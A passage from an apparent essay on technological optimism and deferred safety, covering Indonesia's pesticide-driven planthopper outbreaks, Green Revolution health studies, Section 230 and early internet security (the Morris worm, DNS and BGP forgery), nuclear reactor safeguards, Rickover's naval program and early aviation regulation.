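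Planthopper outbreaks began in the mid-1970s. IRRI bred resistant rice, but the planthoppers adapted to it within a season or two. A variety called IR36, released in 1977, held them back, which should have reduced the need for insecticide. Farmers sprayed more instead, partly because the subsidy hid the cost and partly because each outbreak seemed to prove that spraying was necessary. Heavy spraying also sped up the planthoppers' adaptation to resistant rice. The United Nations University concludes that, by subsidizing insecticide, Indonesia in effect paid for its next outbreak, which destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice over two seasons in 1985 and 1986.

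In the 1960s this was probably an honest mistake rather than a safety shortcut, because nobody understood why planthoppers came back after spraying. Researchers gradually worked out the reason between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, while the subsidy was still growing. By then officials were at least slow to act on the findings. No available document shows an official citing hunger as a reason to ignore the research, but the goal of self-sufficiency gave officials a reason to keep delivering the full package, and bad news about the crop was unwelcome.

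According to Thorburn, local pest observers reported damage to their superiors, who did not want to embarrass their own superiors, so officials at every level between the village and the capital lowered the estimates. The losses of 1985 and 1986 went largely unreported until farmers from Suharto's home village appealed to his brother. The national planning agency then investigated, and scientists brought matchboxes of insects and spiders to the president's office to explain what was happening.

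Suharto signed a decree on 5 November 1986 that banned 57 pesticide products, containing 28 different pesticides, from use on rice. He also more than doubled the number of pest observers, and the government ended its pesticide subsidies within about two years.

### Ecological pest control and its decline

The decree made integrated pest management national policy. Farmers using this approach protect the insects that eat pests, check their fields regularly and spray only when a particular pest threatens serious damage. The first attempt to teach it failed. Instructors spent the whole budget in seven months and reached fewer than a tenth of the 10,300 farmers they had planned to train. Most of the farmers they reached never entered a rice field during the course.

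In 1989 the planning agency and the FAO tried a different approach, in which about 25 farmers met every week for a growing season of roughly twelve weeks. They often compared two plots, one sprayed according to the ministry's guidelines and one managed by the group. They counted insects, drew what they found and kept "insect zoos" under netting to see which species ate which. Participants cut their spraying from an average of 2.8 times a season to less than once, and their yields were slightly higher than those of other farmers.

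Farmers who joined the schools may have been more skilled or interested to begin with, so these results could overstate the schools' effect. The national figures are harder to dismiss. Rice production kept growing from 1987 to 1990, after the government had banned many of the most common insecticides. Resistant rice also helped, but the country clearly had not needed all that spraying to feed itself.

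More than a million farmers had attended a field school by 1999, when the program ended. Suharto, its most powerful supporter, had resigned the year before. The agriculture ministry then relaxed its controls on pesticide sales. In a 2006 interview, the minister said this was safe because Indonesian farmers already knew about integrated pest management. He was using the success of the training as a reason to remove another safeguard, although only about 2% of the country's 44 million rice farmers and agricultural workers had attended the schools.

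Pesticide imports grew from $50 million in 2000 to almost $300 million in 2012. Companies gave farmers free T-shirts, repaired their sprayers and held lotteries for televisions and pilgrimages to Mecca. The ministry again set ambitious production targets, and it promoted hybrid rice that was especially attractive to planthoppers. In 2011 the insects infested about 224,000 hectares on Java and destroyed 36,000, according to official figures that Thorburn thinks are too low. Thorburn had friends and colleagues in the pest-control program and clearly admires it. Wet weather also contributed to the outbreak, but the planthopper's return alongside heavy spraying fits what researchers had learned in the 1980s.

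### What yield figures left out

National yields were a poor warning of this damage because a family's loss of its whole crop would hardly change the average. At 4.5 tons a hectare, the fields lost in 1985 and 1986 would have produced about 1.2 million tons of rice, or perhaps 800,000 tons after milling. That was only about 3% of the 1984 harvest, spread over two seasons.

The higher yields also made pesticides look more effective than they were. Farmers adopted the new seed, fertilizer and sprays together, and harvests doubled, so anyone looking only at the totals would conclude that all three had worked. The harvest figures also left out the poisoning of the people who sprayed. At the field schools, farmers put dye in their sprayers and saw how much of the liquid landed on their bodies.

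Some of the harm fell on people who did not farm. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist writing in The Conversation, reports that only 17% of the fertilizer farmers apply worldwide ends up in food that people eat. Much of the rest washes into rivers and lakes. Villagers who drink from a contaminated well have not weighed a larger harvest against the risk to their children, and may not know about the risk.

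Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon examined that risk in *Seasonal effects of water quality* (2014). Indian states plant their main crops at different times of year, so fertilizer reaches the water in different months. The economists combined water quality measurements with three national health surveys and compared children by the amount of farm chemicals in the water around the time they were conceived. A 10% increase in the chemicals was associated with a roughly 5% rise in infant deaths. The harm was greatest among the children of poor, uneducated women in rural areas.

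Planting seasons also change how hard women work and how much they eat, which could affect a pregnancy. Comparing states with different seasons reduces this problem but may not remove it. The study mainly concerns fertilizer, so it does not show how much harm insecticides caused.

### What a ten-year delay would have cost

*Two Blades of Grass* (2021), by Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender, estimates what countries lost by having to wait for modern crop varieties. Breeders released modern varieties of ten major crops at different times, and countries differed in how well their climate and soil suited each crop. The paper uses these differences to compare countries that could benefit early with those that had to wait. Across 84 countries, it estimates that the new varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010, with further gains as farmers changed how they used land,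 labor and other inputs.

"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" estimates that a ten-year delay would have lowered income per person in the developing world by 17% in 2010. The total loss over 45 years would have been about $83 trillion, roughly one year of world output. The paper also estimates that developing countries would have had 223 million more people, because higher yields and incomes slowed the population growth that Borlaug had feared would use up the gains from better crops.

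In *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (2020), Jan von der Goltz and colleagues matched records of more than 600,000 births in 37 developing countries with maps of where each crop grew and data on when modern varieties spread. They estimated that the new varieties reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points from a starting level of 18%, or 24 to 53 fewer deaths in the first year per 1,000 births.

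This is consistent with Brainerd and Menon, because von der Goltz and colleagues estimated the overall effect of the new crops, including at least some of the harm from the chemicals that came with them. More food might have saved some children even as contaminated water killed others. Together, the two studies suggest that the Green Revolution saved far more infants than it harmed and could have saved more with cleaner water.

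Both studies of benefits depend on statistical comparisons because nobody can observe what would have happened if plant breeding had been slower in the 1960s. The ten-year delay is also much longer than most critics had asked for. But the estimated benefits are large enough that even delaying the seeds worldwide by a year or two would have caused substantial losses.

### The dispute over India's famine

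Some historians think the emergency that justified the hurry was partly a political creation. In *The Hungry World* (2010), Nick Cullather argues that American and Indian leaders used the idea of famine to win support for policies they already wanted. In one example discussed in *Roundtable Review* (Simpson, Foster and colleagues, 2011), President Lyndon Johnson urged Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, to describe the food crisis during the drought of 1966 as a famine. Johnson was releasing American grain a month at a time, on condition that India reform its farming. Emily Rosenberg, one of the reviewers, calls famine in this account "a narrative device" for overcoming opponents in both countries.

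Stone disputes the rest of the familiar story. India imported wheat in the 1960s, he argues, because its government had put industry first, accepted cheap American grain and encouraged farmers to grow export crops such as jute. The wheat boom after 1967 came mainly from higher government prices and the end of the drought. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, so total grain production only returned to its earlier growth rate. India also became dependent on fertilizer, with farmers using 8 kilograms per ton of food in 1965 and 44 in 1980.

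Borlaug had already answered part of this. He measured India's progress from the record harvest of 1964–65, not from the drought years that followed. Wheat production rose from 12.3 million tons that year to 20 million in 1970, a 63% increase that better rain cannot easily explain. He also said that India had little new land to farm. If so, even matching the old rate of growth was an achievement, because it would have been difficult without higher yields.

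The study by Gollin, Hansen and Wingender found gains that followed the release of modern varieties of ten crops across 84 countries, which an increase in Indian wheat prices cannot explain. In 2003, Robert Evenson and Gollin estimated that without modern varieties, people in developing countries would have eaten about 13 to 14% fewer calories in 2000. Neither result shows that the new wheat saved India from a famine in 1967. Several of Cullather's reviewers also wanted a clearer account of what the programs had achieved. Rosenberg thought Cullather had not fully answered how much of the increase in yields came from the new seeds and methods.

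Cullather and Stone give good reasons to doubt that India was on the verge of famine, and that Borlaug's wheat alone prevented one. The case against delay does not depend on an imminent famine, because children were dying every year of ordinary poverty and poor diets, and earlier access to better crops appears to have saved many of them.

### Which parts could have waited

The argument against delay was therefore largely right about the new seeds and the fertilizer and water they needed. It was less convincing about how much fertilizer farmers should use. Indonesia's fertilizer subsidy reached about a third of the government's development budget, and the country's farmers applied some of the largest amounts in Southeast Asia. Rice plants recovered only about 30% of the nitrogen in urea spread on flooded fields, so teaching farmers to waste less would not have prolonged hunger.

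Heeding Sauer's warning would also have caused very little delay. Collectors could have gathered local seed while breeders worked on new varieties, and governments could have let farmers keep some of their old crops instead of cutting them down. Collecting seed later cannot bring back a variety that has already disappeared.

The argument was wrong about routine spraying of rice. Under the earlier waiting model, even a huge benefit did not justify skipping tests of the sprays, because farmers could have planted the new rice without delay while researchers compared sprayed and unsprayed fields. One comparison takes a single growing season, although researchers might have needed several to see an outbreak. Indonesian farmers eventually ran such comparisons themselves, more than twenty years after BIMAS began.

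## Self-government and deferred security on the early internet

Borlaug opposed a ban on DDT partly because he expected other bans to follow. Supporters of the early internet reasoned similarly about government regulation. They saw it as the greatest danger the network faced, so even a modest rule against a real harm could look reckless to them.

Suppose a rule would prevent harm worth h and cost companies c. It is worth adopting if h > c. Now suppose officials also see a chance q that the rule will lead to much heavier regulation, which would destroy future benefits worth G. The condition becomes

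h > c + q × G.

If h is 20 and c is 5, the rule looks sensible. But if G is 1,000 and officials put q at 5%, the right side rises to 55 and they reject the rule. A more utopian vision raises G, so it can lead officials to reject a rule even when everyone agrees about the harm. The argument depends heavily on q, which is usually a guess. With these numbers, the rule is worth adopting if q is below 1.5%. Officials who can easily repeal a bad rule have reason to think q is low.

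Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had the same worry about nuclear power in 1955, but the Commission still licensed every reactor, whereas anyone could open a website without a license.

### The promise of self-government

John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He promised that internet users would create "a civilization of the Mind" and hoped it would be "more humane and fair" than the world governments had made.

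Barlow's declaration rejected the authority of governments altogether in response to one bad rule. In the email that accompanied it, he complained that the new Telecommunications Act threatened people with a $250,000 penalty for swearing online (*A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, 1996). He had a good case, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's restrictions on indecent speech. According to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, Barlow still believed in 2016 that the internet was moving toward independence.

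In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the media historian Fred Turner traces such hopes to the communes of the late 1960s. Many of their members had given up on politics and expected small-scale tools and a shared outlook to change society. Stewart Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them, and in 1985 he helped found the WELL, an online discussion service that Barlow later joined. In the 1990s, writers from this circle helped popularize the idea that people online could govern themselves. Turner also finds that communes without formal rules often came to depend on charismatic leaders and left women with the housework, so there was already some evidence against this vision of self-government.

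The internet's engineers practiced a more modest kind of self-government. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely volunteer body that writes technical standards, has no formal membership and does not decide by majority vote. David Clark of MIT, who had led much of the work on the internet's protocols, summed up its method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". A proposal moves forward when most participants broadly agree and programmers have made it work. This helped the engineers avoid elaborate standards that nobody could build. But running code is mainly evidence that a system works when its users cooperate, and much weaker evidence of how it will behave under attack.

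### What Section 230 protects

The Act that Barlow denounced also contained Section 230, which became one of the main legal protections for online services. Congress included it in response to a 1995 New York court decision. Prodigy, an online service, had removed offensive messages from its boards, and the court held that this made it a publisher, legally responsible for a user's message accusing a brokerage firm of fraud. A service that removed nothing would have faced less legal risk.

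*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, a section of the U.S. Code, changed this in two ways. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum, whether or not the forum removes other posts.

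Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it helped create. It also does not block federal criminal prosecutions or affect copyright and other intellectual property law. Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims in 2018.

Congress wrote the hopeful vision into Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law's findings state that online services had "flourished, to the benefit of all Americans, with a minimum of government regulation", and its stated policy is to keep the market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Congress also wanted to encourage filtering tools to help parents protect their children. It removed a legal penalty for moderating harmful material but did not require services to moderate it.

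The courts soon widened this gap. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Zeran received a flood of threatening calls and sued the company for being slow to remove the messages after he reported them. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected the company even after it knew about the messages. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete almost anything that attracted a complaint. Unlike the government indemnity for reactors, Section 230 provided no money for victims, who often could not identify the person responsible.

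### The 1997 framework for electronic commerce

The government's plans for the network had changed by then. In December 1992, Vice President-elect Al Gore argued that the federal government should build new high-capacity networks and later transfer them to industry (quoted in Simon, *Present at the Creation*, 1998). Less than five years later, the Clinton administration credited the internet's growth to private leadership.

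Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to President Clinton, led the work on *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a new policy the White House released on 1 July 1997. The framework predicted that online commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars a year by the turn of the century, but said governments would have to take a "non-regulatory, market-oriented approach" for the internet to reach its full potential.

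The first of its five principles was that the private sector should lead. Governments should also avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary laws simple and predictable, recognize that the internet differed from broadcasting and telephones, and work toward consistent rules across borders. The administration was especially worried that other countries would impose taxes, licenses or limits on content, and said that "preempting these harmful actions before they take root" was a strong motivation for the strategy.

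The framework called for regulation only when necessary to achieve an important goal with broad support, which put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a new rule. Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow the principles in any future action on electronic commerce (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). That order turned the vision into an instruction to officials, much as Jasanoff and Kim's idea of an imaginary would lead us to expect. The vision also had support outside government. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, noted that the principles closely matched its own (W3C, 1997).

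The administration wanted the government to prosecute fraud and expected that electronic payments might eventually need public rules. On privacy, it preferred self-regulation but promised to reconsider if that failed, and it was particularly concerned about companies collecting information from children. Congress passed a children's privacy law the following year, but 25 years later the country still had no general privacy law for adults.

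### Where security ranked among the design goals

Decisions about technical security had mostly come earlier, and for different reasons. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explained what the engineers working for the Defense Department's research agency had tried to achieve. Their main purpose was to connect existing networks. Clark then listed seven further goals in order of importance:

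1. keep communication going when networks or gateways fail
2. support several types of service
3. accommodate many kinds of network
4. let different organizations manage their own parts
5. be cost effective
6. make it easy to attach a computer
7. account for the resources people use

Clark's list of goals does not include security. Survival came first because the military might need the network in wartime, but his explanation of that goal did not mention deliberate attacks. When he reread the paper in 2013, he found it "somewhat odd" that the word "security" had not come up. He had put security first when he proposed goals for a future internet around 2008.

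The order of the goals affected the design. To survive failures, the gateways that passed data between networks kept no essential record of the conversations they carried. The computers at each end kept those records instead, which meant trusting those computers more. If a gateway failed, data could take another route and the conversation could continue. Because the gateways were so simple, they also had little basis for telling harmful traffic from ordinary traffic.

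In Clark's account, the engineers knew that the organizations running different gateways did not completely trust one another. They could also expect most users to be researchers at universities, companies and government sites, whose institutions could identify and discipline them.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released what is now called a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, describes four ways the worm spread. It guessed passwords, exploited flaws in a mail program and in a program that provided information about users, and used a feature that let people move between trusted computers without a password.

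By the next morning, thousands of machines were infected. Press accounts put the total at about 6,000, or a tenth of the network, but this apparently came from an estimate that MIT had lost a tenth of its own machines. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure is clearly too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500.

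Programmers at Berkeley and other universities studied the worm and posted repairs within about a day. Most sites had removed it by the evening of 4 November. The worm destroyed no files, although experts told the auditors that it could have done so with a few changes. The recovery supports the argument for letting people solve problems as they arise.

The response was also disorganized. Nobody managed the internet as a whole, so people did not know where to report the attack or whose repair to trust. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but made the repairs harder to get. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two software flaws.

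The defense research agency set up a coordination center for computer emergencies at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO wanted more and recommended an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. When GAO's auditors presented their findings to Congress in July 1989, they said many sites had improved their security, but the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that the network remained at risk.

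Some of the weaknesses were security shortcuts rather than honest mistakes. In December 1973 Robert Metcalfe, an engineer working on the ARPANET, warned its users that passwords were too easy to guess. He reported that two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password to one system. Fifteen years later, GAO still found poor password security at many sites. System managers, often researchers doing the job part-time, did not want to inconvenience their colleagues.

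### Why names and routes were easy to forge

The worm attacked individual computers, whose owners could repair them. Two systems that every user relied on were much harder to fix.

The Domain Name System, introduced in 1983, lets a computer ask a server for the numerical address that belongs to a name. The original system had no way to prove that the reply came from the right server. The computer mainly checked that the reply carried the same ID number as its question, and there were only 65,536 possible ID numbers. If the other details were easy to predict, an attacker who sent 100 forged replies with different ID numbers before the real reply arrived had about a 1 in 655 chance of success. After 454 such attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 50%.

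Attackers once had to wait a long time between attempts because servers store the answers they receive. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky showed how to make a server send one new query after another, which allowed the attack to succeed within minutes. Software makers responded by making a second number unpredictable, so attackers had to guess both. DNSSEC, a fuller repair, adds a digital signature to each answer that lets a computer detect a forgery.

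Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, first published in 1989, to decide where to send data. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbors may pass the announcement on. The original protocol did not check whether announcements were true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked to other countries, whose networks followed it because it was more specific than YouTube's own. Much of the world lost access to the site for about two hours.

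Route validation lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject an announcement that conflicts with the record. Such a check would have stopped the YouTube error at any network that used it, but it does not verify the rest of the path.

Engineers published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997 and signed the top level of the domain name system in 2010. By 2024, only about a third of internet users relied on servers that checked the signatures, and fewer than one in ten .com names were signed. Route validation started later but has spread faster. In May 2024, more than half of IPv4 routes had signed records for the first time, although not every network rejects routes that fail the check.

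DNSSEC has spread slowly partly because its benefits depend on other people. Suppose that signing a domain name costs its owner c and would be worth b if everyone checked signatures. If only a share s of users check, signing is worthwhile when s × b > c. With b at 25 and c at 10, that means more than 40% of users must check. But the companies that run the checking servers have little reason to check until more owners sign, so both sides may wait even though everyone would be better off if they all acted.

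The engineers could have avoided much of this by adding signatures while the network was small. GAO reports that a network database listed about 200 host computers in 1982 and more than 60,000 by early 1989. In January 1983, the ARPANET's managers moved all of its computers to the new internet protocols on a single planned date. Nobody could switch today's internet that way, so putting off security turned a hard technical task into a much harder coordination problem.

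### Other reasons for weak security

Barlow's declaration cannot explain choices that engineers made a decade or more earlier, but the network had an older utopian vision. In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the defense agency's computing program, and Robert Taylor, who ran it at the time, predicted that people would be happier online because they could choose companions by shared interests instead of location. Such hopes may have made it easier to think of users as collaborators than as attackers. But I know of no record of anyone rejecting a security measure because it would delay this future.

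The engineers had more ordinary reasons for deferring security. They were building an experimental network for a small community, and security used scarce computing power and made the machines less convenient. A defense official told GAO that decentralization gave the network the flexibility to grow. In the early 1990s, it grew so fast that the list of routes threatened to overwhelm the routing equipment. The 1995 specification for the routing protocol dealt with that problem and contained a one-line notice that it did not discuss security.

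The government also made strong security harder to provide. Vint Cerf, who designed the basic protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency in the 1970s but could not share the classified technology with his academic colleagues. For much of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The 1997 framework called encryption "a double-edged sword" and promoted products that would let investigators with legal authority recover the keys.

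The utopians wanted stronger encryption than the government did. Barlow's foundation campaigned against the export restrictions and supported a successful court challenge to them. The commercial vision also gave people a reason to add safeguards. The framework warned that customers would avoid shopping online if they did not trust the network. Netscape had already added encryption to its web browser in the mid-1990s to protect purchases. The company could do this quickly because only the browser and the store's server had to support the encryption.

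The vision's influence is much easier to document in policy, since both Section 230 and Clinton's order cited the benefits of an unregulated internet as a reason for restraint. But other motives were also strong. Online services wanted protection from lawsuits, and much of the framework reads as a trade policy for an industry in which American companies were ahead. Barlow dated his declaration the same day Clinton signed Section 230 into law, so the declaration could not have influenced it. He and Congress more likely drew on the same widespread optimism.

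### Whether the light rules were a mistake

The best argument for light rules is that nobody in 1996 knew what people would build. A licensing system designed for the services of that year might have protected those services from newcomers. Small forums, volunteer encyclopedias and customer review sites could start cheaply because their owners did not have to check every contribution before publishing it. Without Section 230, many of them could have been ruined by the cost of a single lawsuit, even one they won.

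Many of the internet's failures were also reversible. YouTube's engineers and other network operators corrected the false route within hours. With no reactor core at risk, a regulator who demanded proof of safety in advance might have prevented some attacks but deprived users of years of useful services.

This argument is weaker for harms that nobody can undo. A company can repair the flaw that exposed its customers' medical records, but it cannot make strangers forget what they read. Zeran could not recover the weeks he spent answering threats. These harms were also easy to overlook because they fell on scattered individuals, while the benefits appeared in national growth figures.

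American copyright law suggests that Congress could have chosen a middle course. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and in 1998 Congress protected services from copyright damages if they removed infringing material when its owner notified them. The internet continued to grow rapidly with this degree of legal responsibility. However, people send false notices and cautious companies remove lawful material, as the judges in Zeran's case had feared.

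I think light rules were a reasonable way to begin. Keeping them almost unchanged for decades is much harder to defend. Officials had justified them partly by the uncertainty of a new technology, and by the 2010s they had far more evidence about which harms companies were addressing and which they were ignoring.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Recent lawsuits try to avoid Section 230 by blaming the design of social media rather than the posts. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict against Meta in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Meta asked the judge to throw out the Los Angeles verdict, arguing that the young woman who sued was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.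 The distinction is difficult to draw because an endless feed needs content to hold people's attention.

On 10 August a federal appeals court refused to hear Meta's appeal in a large group of similar cases before they went to trial. The judges held that Section 230 can be a defense against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). About 2,400 lawsuits could therefore continue. The court did not decide whether Section 230 would ultimately defeat them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

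Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks the ruling removed the most valuable part of Section 230, which let judges dismiss bad cases at the earliest stage. A large company can afford to win at trial, but a small forum may delete lawful posts to avoid the expense. His objection is serious, but a rule that ends every case early would also end the good ones before anyone saw the company's internal documents.

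On 26 August, Meta settled claims by 47 states and ended a trial by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement left the legal question unresolved. Earlier that month, Meta had asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let a similar case proceed, as MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported.

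Congress has moved more slowly. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether to give social media companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The House passed a package of bills that several senators called "toothless". A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, on addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

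Other critics think the House package goes too far. Joe Mullin argued in Techdirt in June that its overlapping requirements would lead many companies to check every user's age, so adults would have to reveal sensitive information to use ordinary services. His warning about regulation is more useful than Barlow's because he identifies particular provisions and the harm they would do, and lawmakers can change those provisions without giving up on protecting children.

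## Testing whether hope itself caused the shortcuts

Unlike the internet's builders, supporters of nuclear power thought that one accident might end their industry, and this fear made them strict in some respects. People with great hopes for aviation and genetic engineering also asked for safety rules or wrote their own. Their programs and the Navy's reactors help show whether hope caused the shortcuts elsewhere or merely accompanied them.

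### The accident that could end an industry

In 1947, seven years before private companies could own a reactor, the Atomic Energy Commission appointed a Reactor Safeguard Committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. The committee later became the panel that objected to the Lagoona Beach permit. Engineers often improve a machine by learning from early failures, but Teller thought reactors were too dangerous for this. NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom* quotes him as saying that "the trials had to be on paper". Designers therefore had to describe the worst plausible accident and show that their reactor could prevent it or limit the harm. Teller said the committee was unpopular.

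Teller worried about public opinion as well as physical harm. In 1953, according to Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, Teller warned that one serious accident could be a "psychological disaster" for the peaceful atom. Walker and Wellock find that other supporters also thought an accident could destroy the industry. They had reason to think so, because people already associated the atom with Hiroshima, and utilities that lost confidence in reactors could go on burning coal.

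*The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a mid-1950s paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller, combined great hopes with unusual frankness. They calculated that a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat would still contain as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium a day after it shut down. Nobody had yet died in a runaway reactor, and they attributed this partly to luck. They wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day. They argued that protecting people outside the site was a moral obligation because, unlike the workers, those people had not knowingly accepted any danger.

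The paper also explains why reactors needed automatic shutdown systems. In a badly runaway reactor, power grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time

T = ℓ/k,

where ℓ is the time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and k measures how far the reactor has passed the point at which it can run away. For a large reactor, ℓ might be a thousandth of a second and k might be 0.01, so T is a tenth of a second. Power would then rise about a thousandfold in 0.7 seconds, before an operator could react.

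Distance was the simplest protection. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the committee told the Commission to build its experimental reactors at a remote site, away from its existing laboratories. In 1950 the committee proposed a rule of thumb for how far people should live from a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P,

with R in miles and P in kilowatts of heat. A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts needed five miles. The reactors that utilities were ordering by the late 1960s produced about 3 million kilowatts of heat and would have needed more than 17.

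Utilities had to buy this land, and they wanted to build near their customers. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an undated history, they pressed manufacturers to add backup systems so the empty zone could be smaller. The Commission issued formal site rules in 1962. The NRC explains that under these rules, a person standing at the edge of the zone for the first two hours of an accident could receive no more than 25 rem of whole-body radiation. That was 50 times the yearly limit then recommended for the public. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had objected to putting such numbers in a regulation before experts had reviewed the data more closely.

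Backup systems had therefore replaced some of the distance between reactors and towns instead of adding to it. When research in the 1960s cast doubt on whether the containment building would survive a meltdown, many plants were already close to towns. Walker and Wellock suggest that fear of an accident did not prevent this because officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build reactors. A lack of orders was an immediate threat, while an accident might never happen.

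The fear was also only partly accurate. At a Senate hearing thirty years after Three Mile Island, a speaker said the accident had greatly damaged public confidence and had taken nearly 14 years and about $1 billion to clean up. The speaker also said that American reactors had almost doubled their output since 1979 (Vote Smart, *Hearing of the Subcommittee on Clean Air and Nuclear Safety*). The accident helped stop new construction, but the existing industry kept operating.

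### Rickover's naval reactors

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor program for more than thirty years, described his methods to a House subcommittee two months after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he said that people in charge of a complex technology must resist the inclination "to hope that things will work out" when the evidence suggests otherwise. He thought this was hardest for those who had already put years into a project.

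Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic agency, so he alone answered for research, construction, training and repairs. He required designers to plan for the worst credible conditions rather than average ones. They built a land-based prototype of each type of plant and tested it before the ship's own reactor operated. Specially trained inspectors approved each stage of manufacture, and operators trained for a year before joining their first nuclear ship. Rickover stopped work and ordered equipment rebuilt when he thought it necessary, despite the cost and delay.

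Colleagues often pressed him to make submarines lighter by reducing the radiation shielding, but he refused. He said removing 100 tons would have made a typical submarine 2% lighter but exposed its crew to ten times as much radiation.

By 1979 naval reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If they averaged one accident every 600 reactor-years, they would have only a 5% chance of a record that good. The true rate was probably lower, but the record is far too short to prove that it was one in 100,000 reactor-years.

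This is Rickover's own account, and it covers only reactor accidents. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 men aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor shut down, which left the submarine without enough power to reach the surface, and Rickover's organization later shortened the reactor restart procedure. His critics in the Navy complained that his caution made submarines larger and more expensive, and that he had too much power for too long.

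Rickover's warships are a poor test of whether hope caused the shortcuts, because he was not promising the public a better world. But he was also responsible for Shippingport, the civilian power station in Pennsylvania that the government presented as a showpiece for Atoms for Peace. People had the same hopes for Shippingport as for the reactors that private utilities were building, but Rickover was willing to accept the cost of delay.

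Rickover lacked the independence that reformers usually recommend, since he both promoted naval reactors and judged their safety. But outside reviewers, including the Advisory Committee, also checked the safety of his ships. He had steady support from Congress, and a submarine that failed at sea was useless to the Navy, so he had much less reason than the Commission's licensing staff to fear that strict standards would drive away his customers.

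### Aviation's request for regulation

In the mid-1920s, American airlines had inadequate aircraft, few proper airports, no liability insurance and a skeptical public. Their leaders asked the government to regulate them. The FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* explains that they believed the airplane would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation the only industry that wanted regulation. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* calls this an exaggeration and describes a divided industry and members of Congress who feared that federal rules would override the states.

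President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and former flight instructor who had helped write it, became the first regulator. His rules required licenses for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate or foreign commerce, with a $500 fine for failing to apply. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* adds that doctors examined pilots, inspectors tested new aircraft, and his staff built lighted routes and radio beacons.

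But the Act also required MacCracken's office to promote aviation. The office had to publish the causes of accidents, and it did so until the industry protested. It then released only statistics, twice a year. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, describes a crash near Kansas City in January 1930, after which airline employees destroyed the wreckage with a federal inspector's permission. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," the inspector explained, adding that wreckage made a bad impression. Johnson also reports that the government sometimes gave its findings to the airline but not to the families of the dead.

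MacCracken had a serious argument for confidentiality. Investigators could not force anyone to testify, and witnesses spoke more freely if lawyers could not use their words in court. In one case a friend of a dead pilot admitted in confidence that both men had been drinking before the flight. But a law could have protected witnesses without hiding the causes of crashes, and a senator had proposed one in 1929. The office changed its policy only after a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, the country's most famous football coach.

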